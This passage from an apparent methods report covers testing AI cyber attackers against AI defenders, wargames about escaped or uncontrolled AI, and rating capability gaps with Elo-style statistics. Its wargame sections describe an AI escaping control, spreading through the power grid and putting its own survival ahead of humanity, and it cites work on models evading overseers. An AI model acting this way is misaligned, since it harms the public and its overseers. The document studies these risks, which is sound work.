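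2. Set aside at least two attackers and two defenders for the final test, preferably from other developers. Nobody who tunes the competing agents should see them.
3. In each round, play the current attacker against the current defender. Also play each of them against the opponent's version from round one.
4. Plot all three win rates by round, with confidence intervals.
5. When the stopping rule applies, freeze both sides and play them against the opponents from step 2.

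The results might look like this:

| Round (invented numbers) | Current attacker against current defender | Current attacker against first defender | First attacker against current defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 34% | 55% | 14% |
| 6 | 31% | 72% | 6% |

Both sides improved a lot, which shows in the last two columns of win rates but not in the first. If the attackers from step 2 won 55% of matches against the first defender and 52% against the final one, the defender would have learned to stop one opponent but hardly anything that helps against others.

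Some stopping rules distort the result. If testers keep running an attack with a 10% success rate until it first works, and then report one success divided by the number of attempts, they will report 26% on average. Shen and colleagues let users stop a contest at a target success rate or after a winning streak, which is useful during development. Their reports include the condition that ended the run, so readers can take it into account.

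A fixed number of rounds avoids this problem. Testers who instead stop when the win rate levels off need enough runs to tell that it has. With 100 runs per round and a win rate of about 30%, the difference between two rounds has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so testers who stopped after a change of less than 5 points would often do so by chance.

### When the first success is final

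Some attacks can't be undone. A hospital can't make stolen patient records secret again, even if it can restore encrypted files from a backup. For such attacks, rounds after the first success are irrelevant, and averaging over many rounds can be badly misleading. In the example where the defender halves the attacker's chance after each failure, the average chance over 20 attempts is only 1%, but the first attempt has a 10% chance of success, and the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 19%.

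The right number to report depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. If a failed attack exposes the attacker and ends the campaign, one round is the right model and the figure is 10%. If the attacker can fail undetected and try again, the figure may be closer to 88%. In both cases, the defender should not have seen the attack before, because a defender that has learned from earlier rounds is no longer surprised.

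An attacker may rehearse hundreds of times before a single real attack. Testers can model this by letting the attacker adapt over many rounds against a copy of the defence, then counting only one match against the real defence. The defender can rehearse too, with its own red team. Testers would benefit from varying how closely the attacker's practice copy resembles the real network, because an attacker who has bought the same security product knows much less than one who has stolen the network's plans.

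## Running wargames with human players and judges

In a wargame, people play the leaders on each side, and judges decide what their choices lead to. A cyber range can show whether an AI agent gets into a power company's network, but researchers need wargames to study whether the government would then shut down the country's data centres, whether a rival state would help, or how the public would react. Wargames can also cover physical operations that nobody could rehearse at full scale, such as a raid on a data centre.

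Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, uses the analyst Peter Perla's definition of a wargame as a model of warfare without real forces, in which events and the players' decisions affect each other. A panel discussion about a crisis, which insiders call a BOGSAT ("bunch of guys sitting around a table"), doesn't qualify.

### A game step by step

Suppose researchers want to know how a government would respond if an AI system escaped its developer's control and spread through the power grid. A one-day game might run as follows:

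1. The designers write a scenario. It gives the date, the AI available to each side and an opening event, such as blackouts in two cities.
2. They assign roles, such as the government, the AI's developer, a power company, a rival state, the press and the escaped AI. Each player gets goals and resources.
3. Each team receives only the information it would have in reality. The government knows about the blackouts but not their cause.
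4. In each turn, which stands for a week, the teams write down their moves and what they expect them to achieve.
5. The judges decide what happens and tell each team what it would find out.
6. After the last turn, the players reveal what they knew and why they acted. Analysts then trace each outcome back to the players' decisions and the judges' rulings.

Players on the same side may also hide things from each other. In *Millennium Challenge 2002*, a US military exercise, the commander of the opposing force hid many of his plans from the person playing his own country's leader. He suspected that player of doing the same, and *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge* (2002) records that he was right.

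Step 5, adjudication, most affects what the result means. Rubel distinguishes two kinds. In a rigidly assessed game, written rules and tables determine every outcome. In a freely assessed game, umpires decide, and they may choose outcomes that lead to a situation the sponsor wants the players to face. Rubel considers free assessment useful for discovering flaws in a plan, but not for finding out who would win.

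Under rigid rules, luck can decide a wargame. In a board game at the US Naval War College, a small Red force beat a larger Blue fleet after rolling a one or a two on a ten-sided die five times in a row. The chance of that is 0.2⁵, or about 3 in 10,000. A Blue player complained that it was "a dice game, not a capabilities game". Such luck would hardly matter over a thousand repetitions, but most wargames run only once.

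### Assumptions about the defending AI

Designers of a game about AI attacks have to make at least four assumptions about the defence, and can easily make them without noticing.

Designers can settle what the defending AI may do by choosing a defender level, as testers do for a cyber range. Without one, a judge may let the AI disconnect a power station in one turn and require a minister's approval for the same action in the next.

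Designers also have to make assumptions about how quickly organisations deploy the AI. If a player announces that every hospital will install a new defensive tool, a judge could rule that this takes one week or that it takes two years, and the ruling may decide the game.

Trust is different because players can decide for themselves whether to trust the AI. The organisers can show the player acting as minister the AI's advice and its record of past errors, then see whether the player follows the advice. If a judge instead rules that the government trusts its AI, the game loses one of the few things that human players are well placed to show.

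The hardest assumption is who wins when one AI attacks another. Few judges have seen such a contest, and many will fall back on a general impression of whether AI favours attackers. A written rule at least makes the impression visible. In this invented example, the attacker rolls a ten-sided die for each power company and needs to take over three companies to cause a national blackout:

| AI on each side (invented numbers) | Attacker succeeds on | Chance for one company | Chance for all three |
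|---|---|---|---|
| Defender's AI is a generation ahead | 1–2 | 20% | 0.8% |
| Same generation | 1–5 | 50% | 12.5% |
| Attacker's AI is a generation ahead | 1–8 | 80% | 51% |

This game can show how a government behaves once its AI starts losing. A blackout in the game would not be evidence that AI attackers beat AI defenders, because the designers chose the odds. Where possible, those odds should be measured in matches on a cyber range so that the judge doesn't have to guess them.

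Some subjects are hard to reduce to rules of this kind. CIMSEC, a maritime security forum, notes that cyber warfare is complex, new and poorly understood, and that discussing it during a game is an accepted alternative to writing rules for it. Discussion is reasonable for exploring a problem, but the organisers should report it as expert opinion.

### Making the assumptions explicit

Before the game, the designers can write down every rule about AI, with a number or range and the reason for it. If the players try something the rules don't cover, the judge writes a new rule and uses it for the rest of the game.

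The next step is to play games in pairs that differ in one assumption. For example, one group plays with defensive AI that takes a week to deploy and the other with AI that takes six months. The organisers assign players to the groups at random and keep everything else the same, including the judges. Using the same players twice would mean recruiting fewer people, but they would know what was coming the second time. If the government asks its rival for help only in the six-month version, deployment time may affect diplomacy, and it's worth running more pairs to check.

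It also helps to have separate judges. Two judges can rule on each contest in private before the organisers announce a result. Suppose they rule on 40 contests between AIs (again invented). The first judge awards 24 to the attacker and the second awards 26, and they agree on 30 of the 40, or 75%. That sounds good, but judges who ruled at random in the same proportions would agree on

0.60 × 0.65 + 0.40 × 0.35 = 53%

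A common measure of agreement, kappa, subtracts this from the observed agreement and divides by the most that the judges could have gained over chance:

κ = (0.75 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) ≈ 0.47

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. At 0.47, the result of a game could easily depend on who was judging. The organisers can look for the contests that caused most of the disagreement and write clearer rules for those. (High agreement doesn't make the judges right, because they may share the same mistaken view of AI.)

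An organisation that can't afford a second judge on the day can have one review the written moves later. If that judge would have reversed a ruling in turn 2, everything afterwards depends on a disputed decision, and the organisation should mention this in its report.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

The best-known dispute about a wargame's rules concerns an exercise the US Joint Forces Command held in July and August 2002. According to an Army Times article quoted in *Recommended reading* (2008), the exercise cost $250 million and involved 13,500 participants at 17 simulation sites and nine live training sites. The command's head, General Kernan, had called it the key to military transformation because it would test new concepts that relied on superior information.

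Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded Red, a fictional state in the Persian Gulf. He attacked first, with missiles and small boats, and sank 16 American warships in the simulation. The organisers restored the ships, restricted what Red could do, and continued the exercise, which Blue, the American side, won.

Van Riper said that the organisers had scripted almost the whole exercise so that it would appear to confirm their ideas. In an interview that *The Millennium Challenge Of 2002* (2025) reproduces, he said he was angry about the wasted money, but angrier that the military was adopting an idea that had never been tested in a real experiment.

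The command disagreed, and Vice Admiral Marty Mayer said that Van Riper had been free in some parts of the exercise and constrained in others so that the planned experiments and training could go ahead. The command's spokesman, John Carman, said that the game had properly validated all the major concepts, according to the encyclopedia article *Millennium Challenge 2002*. But Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002* reports that the command acknowledged in its own review that limits on free play had ensured a Blue victory.

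Restoring the ships made sense for training, since thousands of people would otherwise have had little to do for the rest of the exercise. Carman's claim is much harder to defend, because once the organisers had ruled out Red's best moves, a Blue victory could no longer show that Blue's concepts worked against an opponent free to choose its own moves.

Umpires sometimes have good reason to overrule a result. When the Japanese navy rehearsed the 1942 Battle of Midway as a wargame, umpires restored a carrier that American bombers had sunk in the game. Historians often cite this as arrogance, but Rubel thinks the umpires were right, because the sinking depended on a very unlikely dice roll. That reason doesn't apply to Van Riper's success, which came from his plan.

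Organisers of games about AI will face the same temptation. If the player representing an escaped AI takes over the power grid in the first turn, the organisers will want to undo the move so that the ministers taking part still have something to do. They should record the takeover as the end of the first game, then restart under different rules and report that as a second game.

### Exercises on advanced AI

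Intelligence Rising began in 2018 as a free-form exercise and got firmer rules the following year. Its players represent states and AI companies racing to develop radically transformative AI. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, draw on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years. They conclude, among other things, that races are destabilising, that international cooperation is crucial for avoiding catastrophe, and that cybersecurity plays a critical role in AI development.

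The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, has run its own exercise more than 30 times. It takes four hours and needs 8 to 14 people. The game starts in April 2027 of the group's AI 2027 scenario, when an American company has just built an AI that codes better than any human and China has stolen a copy. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, advertises a later version that starts in January 2028. Each half-hour turn covers one to three months, and a facilitator called "Reality" settles contested actions, rolling dice when the outcome is uncertain.

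One participant plays the AIs. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes taking this role and rolling dice to determine the AI's values. The rolls produced an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of humanity's good. Adler also points out that a human player's plans are probably all worse than a superintelligence's. This could make the AI side too weak, though a generous facilitator can make it too strong by letting vague plans succeed.

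RAND, a US research organisation, ran its *Robot Insurgency* scenario four times in 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants played senior officials advising the US president. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. In the second, set a week later, the officials learn that uncontrolled AI agents are responsible and are spreading around the world.

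The participants' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China was behind the attack, they wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan, but if a rogue AI was, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They thought it would be very hard to do both, so they asked for a way to identify the attacker sooner. They also looked for steps that would make sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

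| Exercise | AI available to defenders | What the organisers say they get from it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | Whatever the states and companies develop during the race | Recurring patterns, and players who understand AI governance better |
| AI Futures Project | Very capable AI, which may have goals of its own | Help in thinking about how advanced AI might develop |
| RAND's *Robot Insurgency* | No special defensive AI; vulnerabilities are about the same as today's | Issues to resolve, and capabilities and plans to prepare |

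RAND's exercise comes closest to a static baseline. In every run, some participants said that defending against attacks like those in the exercise would probably require AI, but they could only ask for a plan to develop it. Smith and colleagues suggest that future runs could give players rapid attribution or better-protected infrastructure. Comparing those runs with the original ones would be a good start on paired games, but the players would need to be similar. In the original exercise, nine of the 12 participants in the third run were junior analysts, whereas all 11 in the fourth were current or former government officials.

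By Perla's definition, the RAND exercise isn't quite a wargame, because nobody plays the attacker and the second turn is written in advance. The AI agents spread no matter what the players decided in the first turn. The list of capabilities that officials wanted is still valid, but the exercise can't show whether those capabilities would have stopped the AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes another crisis exercise, in which some participants played the opposing side, China.

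In the AI Futures exercise, defenders have the strongest AI but can't be sure it is on their side. One participant played two variants. The humans won easily when a cautious US government led an international pause, and the AIs won easily when China was the cautious government. The AIs' goals may also have differed between the two games, because whoever plays the AIs draws their goals at random, so the change of government may not explain the change in outcome. The participant also thought that real AIs might be less persuasive than those in the game. A rule for how often an AI adviser can persuade a minister would make the game's assumption about persuasiveness testable.

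### Language models as players

A wargame with a dozen officials is hard to repeat, but researchers could run it a thousand times if language models replaced the officials. The CIA and the investment firm In-Q-Tel have experimented with games that combine human players and language models. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025) describes a system in which people play open-ended wargames alongside or against characters played by language models.

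In *Human vs. Machine*, the best comparison with human experts, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave 214 national security experts and several language models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups took broadly similar approaches but differed significantly in individual actions, and the models could be more aggressive. When the models simulated a discussion among team members, the characters got along implausibly well. It made no significant difference whether the researchers described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths.

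Newer models also escalate. In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three models played leaders of nuclear powers against each other, and at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of the 21 games. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson had AI players represent two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. They argue that nobody yet knows why such players escalate. The cause could be the texts the models learned from, their instructions, or the rules of the game. Researchers could begin to separate these causes by keeping the same model and changing the instructions and rules one at a time.

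Until somebody does, more runs will mostly give a more precise estimate of how one model plays. Suppose two models each play 1,000 games, and model A starts a war in 80% of them and model B in 20%. The margin of error for each is only about 2.5 percentage points, but switching models changes the result by 60 percentage points. Both figures could be far from what a real government would do.

Copying human players perfectly might not be enough either. Rubel warns that people are more aggressive in wargames than in real life, because nobody dies and players don't face what would happen after the last move. A model that matched them would be too aggressive as well. In *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, Cohen (2026) argues that even a model that could mirror human decisions in a wargame would not capture how weird people are.

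Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no wargame using language models should inform policy or crisis response without a safety case that others can audit. Matlin is especially concerned about models that act as judges, because the same system may decide both what a player attempts and what happens as a result. Matlin thinks the proper use of these games today is to stress-test AI agents that might influence real decisions.

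A language model may represent an AI attacker better than a person would, at least for learning how current models behave. Designers can also have models play hundreds of trial games, varying one assumption at a time. They can then run games with human players to examine the assumptions that mattered most, and leave the models' win rates out of the conclusions.

### What wargames can establish

The AI Futures Project says that all of its games include cyberattacks, some include a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalate to a world war. Rubel's account explains why the share of games that end in a world war should not be used to estimate the risk of one, even if many more games were played. If three games in 30 had ended in a world war, for example, it would be a mistake to put the risk at 10%.

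He describes knowledge from wargames as *indicative*. A game can point to possibilities and to likely links between causes and effects, but someone has to judge whether they apply to a real conflict. To show how counting losses can mislead, he imagines two games in which the Navy loses several ships of the same type. One game tested how well those ships could defend themselves. In the other, the umpires sank them to see how commanders would handle the reports. Adding up the losses from both games would suggest that the ships defend themselves poorly, even though only the first game tested this.

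The AI exercises have similar problems. Facilitators choose an opening in which a crisis is likely, players know the game is about AI, and the organisers may change the scenario between runs. The share of games that end in disaster therefore reflects how the games were set up as well as how the world works. Several games under the same rules can still show how factors relate to each other, as CIMSEC notes, although large games are hard to repeat.

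Some findings need only one game. In a homeland security exercise that Rubel describes, a state agency learned that it had to formally request federal help rather than wait for it. If a game about an AI attack reveals that nobody has the authority to shut down a data centre, the organisers can check the law without running another game.

Rubel also makes an exception for how people communicate and give orders during a game, because this behaviour is real even though the war is simulated. Researchers can treat it as experimental data, and have run simple games many times to collect it. The same should apply to people who use a real AI defence tool during a game. Researchers can measure how long players take to approve the tool's advice and how often they accept bad advice, though players may behave differently in a real emergency.

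A sponsor may also ignore a correct warning. During the Midway rehearsal, somebody asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese fleet while it was attacking the island. The planners had no time to start again, but they didn't even add search flights in the direction an ambush would come from. The American carriers later carried out such an ambush. Rubel recommends having people with no stake in the plan analyse the game and report directly to the head of the sponsoring organisation. For a game about an AI company's defences, the analysts would come from outside the company, and its safety staff couldn't edit the report before the analysts delivered it.

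## Turning win rates into estimates of a capability gap

Testers can repeat a match on a cyber range often enough to get a usable win rate, which wargame organisers can rarely do. But a win rate describes only one attacker against one defender on one set of networks. To predict what would happen if the attacker's AI improved, or if a hospital kept last year's defensive AI, testers need to estimate the *capability gap*. This is how far one side's AI is ahead of the other's, in a stated unit such as model generations, months or computing power.

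### From odds to ratings

Suppose each player has a strength *s*, which is a positive number, and the odds that player 1 beats player 2 are *s*₁ to *s*₂. If the strengths are 3 and 1, player 1 wins 75% of the time. In general, player 1's chance of winning is

*p* = *s*₁ / (*s*₁ + *s*₂)

This is the Bradley–Terry model. Taking logarithms turns the ratio of strengths into a difference:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = ln *s*₁ − ln *s*₂

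The left-hand side is the *log-odds* of a win. It is 0 at a win rate of 50%, about 1.1 at 75% and about 2.2 at 90%.

The Elo scale, best known from chess, is the same model in different units. It gives 400 points for each factor of ten in the odds, so

Elo gap = 400 × log₁₀(*p* / (1 − *p*))

and one unit of log-odds is about 174 points. As *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) points out, only the differences between ratings mean anything. A rating of 1,600 is uninformative until readers know who else is on the scale.

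If an attacker wins 30 of 40 runs, its win rate is 75% and the gap is about 191 points. The 95% confidence interval for the win rate runs from about 60% to 86%, which corresponds to a gap of 69 to 313 points. Four times as many runs would roughly halve the width of this interval.

The estimated gap depends on how testers count ties. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), pairs of AI agents attacked and defended 10 machines in 20-minute matches, and they tied on 40–50% of the machines. Leaderboards usually count a tie as half a win. By that rule, a model that wins on three machines, ties on five and loses on two scores 55% and leads by 35 Elo points. If testers leave out the ties, it scores 60% and leads by 70. *CAIBench* interprets the ties as a sign that the models were about equally capable, but two agents also tie if neither achieves anything in 20 minutes.

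### Attackers that always win

If the attacker wins all 40 runs, the estimated odds are infinite and so is the estimated gap, a problem that *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) also addresses. The data support only a lower bound on the gap. The true win rate is probably at least 91%, which would put the attacker at least about 400 Elo points ahead.

Software for fitting ratings may print an ordinary number even when one side wins every match, because many programs subtract a small penalty for extreme ratings to keep the estimates finite. With the penalty in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, 40 wins out of 40 would give a gap of about 1,100 points. A penalty ten times as large would give about 780. Because this difference comes entirely from the penalty, testers should report the lower bound on the gap instead.

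Large gaps are hard to measure even when the weaker side sometimes wins. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), the weakest program was almost 1,200 points below a program that solves the game, so it should beat that program about once in 1,000 games. In 300 games, it would have a 74% chance of winning none.

Testers can instead add opponents of intermediate strength. Three steps of 400 points, with 100 games each, would measure the same gap to within about 200 points. But this works only if the gaps between neighboring opponents add up to the full gap. *On the Limitations of Elo* argues that real games often have a clear order of players without being additive in this way. For example, if A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, Elo predicts that A beats C 90% of the time. The real figure could be 80%, with the order of the players unchanged.

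### Separate strengths for attack and defence

Ordinary Elo gives each player a single rating. That suits chess, where both players have the same role and can swap colours to cancel the advantage of moving first. But attackers and defenders have different roles, and a model may be better at one than the other.

Some researchers therefore estimate two ratings per model. *The Token Games* (2026), in which language models set puzzles for each other, measures each model's skill at setting puzzles separately from its skill at solving them. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) rated models both as overseers and as opponents trying to get past one, and found that the two ratings improved at different rates in different games.

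For a cyber range, the model becomes

log-odds that the attacker wins = *a* − *d* + *r*

where *a* is the attacker's strength, *d* is the defender's strength and *r* is the *role advantage*, the part of the result that comes from attacking or defending in a given setting and not from having the stronger model. A network full of unpatched flaws has a high *r*, and a well-protected one has a low *r*. Budgets and time limits affect it too.

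A 50% win rate therefore means that *a* + *r* equals *d*, not that the two sides have equally capable AI. On a well-protected network, an attacker that wins half its matches may have a much better model than the defender.

Win rates alone can't separate the three terms. If every defender's strength and *r* were both one unit higher, all the predicted win rates would stay the same. Mirror matches, in which the same model attacks and defends, can separate them if the testers assume that a model is equally strong in both roles. Then *a* and *d* cancel, and the log-odds of a mirror match equal *r*.

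### How far ahead must the attacker be?

In an invented case, the attacker wins 12 of 40 mirror matches, or 30%. The role advantage is ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85, so this network favours the defender. Suppose also that each model generation adds 0.8 to the log-odds for whichever side has it. The attacker's chance of winning then depends on its lead as follows:

| Attacker's lead in generations (invented numbers) | Attacker wins |
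|---|---|
| −1 | 16% |
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 49% |
| 2 | 68% |
| 3 | 83% |
| 4 | 91% |

A 90% win rate requires log-odds of 2.20. The attacker also has to make up the 0.85 that it loses by attacking, so the lead it needs is

(2.20 + 0.85) / 0.8 ≈ 3.8 generations

This answer is sensitive to almost everything that goes into it:

| Change to the calculation | Lead needed |
|---|---|
| None | 3.8 generations |
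| Mirror-match win rate is 18%, the low end of the interval for 12 wins in 40 | 4.6 |
| Mirror-match win rate is 45%, the high end | 3.0 |
| A generation adds 0.5 | 6.1 |
| A generation adds 1.1 | 2.8 |
| The attacker has to win 99% of matches | 6.8 |
| Testers ignore the role advantage | 2.7 |

The gain per generation is especially hard to estimate precisely. If the testers use 40 mirror matches and 40 matches in which the attacker is one generation ahead, the 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 1.7, so they can't be sure that the newer model is the better attacker. With 400 of each, the interval narrows to about 0.5 to 1.1. If each generation adds about the same amount, the testers can instead use an attacker three generations ahead, and 40 matches of each kind then give an interval of about 0.4 to 1.2.

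#### Is a model equally strong in both roles?

The lead an attacker needs can stay the same even if this assumption is wrong. Suppose every model is a better defender than attacker by 0.4. The true role advantage is then −0.45, not −0.85, but the attacker still needs a lead of 3.8 generations because it faces the same 0.4 disadvantage in every match.

It matters much more if attack and defence improve at different rates. Suppose each generation adds 1.1 to attack but only 0.5 to defence. An attacker that gets newer models while the defender keeps its old one then needs a lead of 2.8 generations. If the attacker keeps its model and the defender uses older ones, the same win rate takes a lead of 6.1 generations, so a single number for the lead would be meaningless. Testers can check whether the rates differ by running mirror matches with several generations. In this example, the attacker's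 win rate in mirror matches would rise from 30% to 44% in the next generation and 59% in the one after.

Shared blind spots are a further problem for mirror matches. In the earlier example with two model families, attackers did better against the other family's defender than against their own, by an average of 0.63 in log-odds. If the same difference applied here, the attacker would need a lead of only 3.0 generations against a defender from another family.

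The formula is also an approximation. In the earlier table of old and new AI, adding the changes in log-odds predicts a success rate of 51% when both sides have new AI. The table's rate is 45%, so this prediction is too high, though closer than the 55% from adding percentage points. A more flexible model could include an extra term for each pairing, but it would need many more runs.

### Units for the gap

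| Unit | Useful for | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Model generations | A laboratory comparing its own models | Generations aren't evenly spaced |
| Months | Defenders planning how soon to prepare | The lag depends on the test and the pace of progress |
| Training compute | Forecasts of future models | Developers often keep it secret, and better methods reduce the amount needed |
| Spending at run time | Estimating what it would cost to catch up | Extra spending may stop helping |
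| Human-equivalent skill | Explaining a result to people outside the field | AI and people find different tasks difficult |

Version numbers are a poor guide to model generations. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), which rates 39 language models at chess, gives Gemini 3.8 Flash 1,460 points and Gemini 4 Argon 1,372. Testers who express a capability gap in generations should name the models and give the measured difference between them.

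The same ratings show why it matters whether resource use is measured in tokens or money. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026) identifies models whose rating no other model can match with the same resources or less. Among the ten highest-rated chess models, GPT-6 Astra meets this standard in tokens, since the models rated above it all use more, but not in money, since Gemini 3.8 Flash has a slightly higher rating and costs 4 cents per turn compared with GPT-6 Astra's 31.

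*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gives each system a separate rating at each token budget. Testers could do the same for attackers and defenders, then estimate how large a budget the weaker side would need to match the stronger one. This would complement the plot of win rate against budget ratio, which covers one pair of models. The paper also scores past human submissions with the same evaluator and enters them in the same tournament. Testers could similarly rate a professional red team on a cyber range by having it attack the same defenders as the AI.

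Another way to compare AI with people is to measure how long the tasks it can complete would take a person. According to The Decoder, Lyptus Research used 291 tasks to measure offensive cyber capability this way. Since 2024, the length of task that the best models can handle has doubled every 5.7 months, reaching about three hours with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex.

With a budget of ten million tokens instead of two million, GPT-5.3 Codex's figure rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At one doubling every 5.7 months, that increase equals about ten months of progress. An estimate that the attacker is ten months ahead could therefore reflect either a better model or a token budget five times as large.

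### Computing power and win rates in Hex

An early attempt to express win rates in terms of compute used Hex, a board game in which two players race to connect their own sides of the board. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 programs on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved copies of them at different stages of training. Each pair of players played 1,024 games, with each moving first in half of them.

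Between the weakest play and perfect play, ten times as much training compute was worth about 500 Elo points. Jones sums this up by saying that a player needs about twice its opponent's compute to win two thirds of the time. (Strictly, 500 points per factor of ten gives 70%.)

A toy model gives a similar answer. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice its opponent's compute wins two thirds of the time. This is the Bradley–Terry model with compute as the strength, and it implies a gap of 400 Elo points for each factor of ten in compute. Jones suggests that Hex might work the same way, with each player having a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, but adds that the similarity could be a coincidence.

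On the 9×9 board, a player trained with ten times as much compute also needed only about a fifteenth as much compute during play to perform equally well. If something similar were true of network defence, an organisation with a weaker model could sometimes compensate by using more compute at run time.

*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that later work found similar scaling in the board games Connect Four and Pentago. The attacker with a lead of 3.8 generations is about 530 Elo points ahead, which in Hex would take about 11 times the compute. But the Hex figure comes from small programs that learned a single game from scratch, and the compute needed to gain the same lead in attacking a network could be very different.

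Jones also found that results on small boards predicted results on larger ones. Small cyber ranges may predict large ones less well, because a larger network also has different software, older machines and more people who make mistakes.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

The gap in months matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download. It determines how long defenders have to prepare before an attacker can use today's best capabilities without the developer's safeguards. It also matters to an organisation that has to defend itself with an open-weight model.

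In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. The best open-weight model on its cyber index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the score of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

Other estimates differ, partly because they use different models and tests. AISI found that the earlier GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on narrow hacking tasks and almost seven months behind on cyber ranges, which it considers weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. CAISI compared the same model's cyber capabilities to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and its overall capabilities to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

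On CAISI's tests, the open model was further behind in general than in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's figures suggest the opposite, since they put the general lag at four months in May. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the general lag in early December at 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo.

The choice between these figures can change the conclusion of a test. Suppose the attacker has the best closed model and the defender has the best open one, a new generation comes out every four months, and everything else is as in the invented case above. If the open model lags by three months, the attacker has a 44% chance of winning. If it lags by six and a half months, the attacker's chance is 61%.

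Even the cyber estimates don't directly measure how far behind a defender would be. Epoch AI built its index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well AI can write exploits, and AISI's ranges have no active defenders. An open model could be six months behind at writing exploits and two months behind at reading security records, or the reverse. Matches in which the open model defends would be much better evidence.

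A lag is also a poor measure of what the weaker model can do. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a second study from October, in which GLM-5.3 worked from security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet sent to users. It turned them into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A defender who hasn't installed the fix is still vulnerable to such an exploit, even though a better model exists.

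### Cycles

A single rating assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. This can fail badly. Imagine three teams, each with an attacker and a defender:

- Team A attacks with stolen passwords, and its own defence is weak against planted instructions.
- Team B attacks through software flaws, and its defence is weak against stolen passwords.
- Team C attacks with planted instructions, and its defence is weak against software flaws.

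Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. All three get the same Elo rating, which predicts that each has a 50% chance of winning any match against the others.

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, give a real example from Go, with two versions of the program AlphaGo and a rival program called Zen:

| Match | Actual result | Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (value network) against AlphaGo (policy network) | 70% | 41% |
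| AlphaGo (policy network) against Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen against AlphaGo (value network) | 60% | 42% |

Elo ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. To detect a cycle, testers can add up the log-odds of each player beating the next around the loop. If a single rating per player explains the results, the sum is zero. If each of three players beats the next 70% of the time, the sum is about 2.5. In a table of attackers against defenders, testers can do the equivalent by checking whether the log-odds gap between two attackers is the same against every defender.

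One remedy that Balduzzi and colleagues propose is multidimensional Elo. Each player gets an ordinary rating and also a pair of numbers that describe its style, and the prediction becomes

log-odds = *r*₁ − *r*₂ + (*x*₁*y*₂ − *y*₁*x*₂)

where *r* is the rating and *x* and *y* describe the style. The term in brackets can favour A over B, B over C and C over A at the same time. It predicted the right favourite in all three Go matches. It also needs more data, since every player has three numbers instead of one.

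Their other remedy, *Nash averaging*, also deals with duplicates. Suppose A, B and C form a perfect cycle and the testers add a second copy of C. B's average result goes up because it beats C, and A's goes down because it loses to C, though neither player has changed. The same could happen if a test included five defenders that all used the same AI product. Nash averaging finds a mixture of players that no other mixture can beat on average and rates every player against that mixture. A second copy of C makes no difference to the ratings, since the two copies share C's weight in the mixture.

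The ratings still depend on which players the testers include, and a small change in the results can shift the mixture sharply. The method also sets the weights, so it might give almost all the weight to two excellent defenders that hardly any organisation uses, when a government would rather know about the ones hospitals run. In that case, it is better to weight the defenders by how common they are and publish the whole table.

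#### Do cycles disappear as players improve?

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that most games people enjoy playing have a similar structure. They collected players of very different strength for nine games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and StarCraft II, and grouped those that no rating could separate. The groups were small among the worst players, largest in the middle and small again near the top, like a spinning top. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same shape in records of human games from two chess websites.

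This would help testers, because a single rating would get more accurate as AI improved. But it may not apply to network security. Blotto, a game in which players divide their troops among several battlefields, didn't have this shape. Better players had to mix more strategies. A defender who has to spread a budget over 200 services has a similar problem. Even in Go, amateurs beat an attacking program that had beaten KataGo, which beats any human.

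### Shared networks and pooled runs

The confidence intervals so far assume that every run is independent. Runs on the same network aren't, because they share its flaws and its layout. Suppose testers run 20 matches on each of 10 networks, and the correlation between runs on the same network is 0.3. The number of independent runs that would give the same precision is

200 / (1 + 19 × 0.3) ≈ 30

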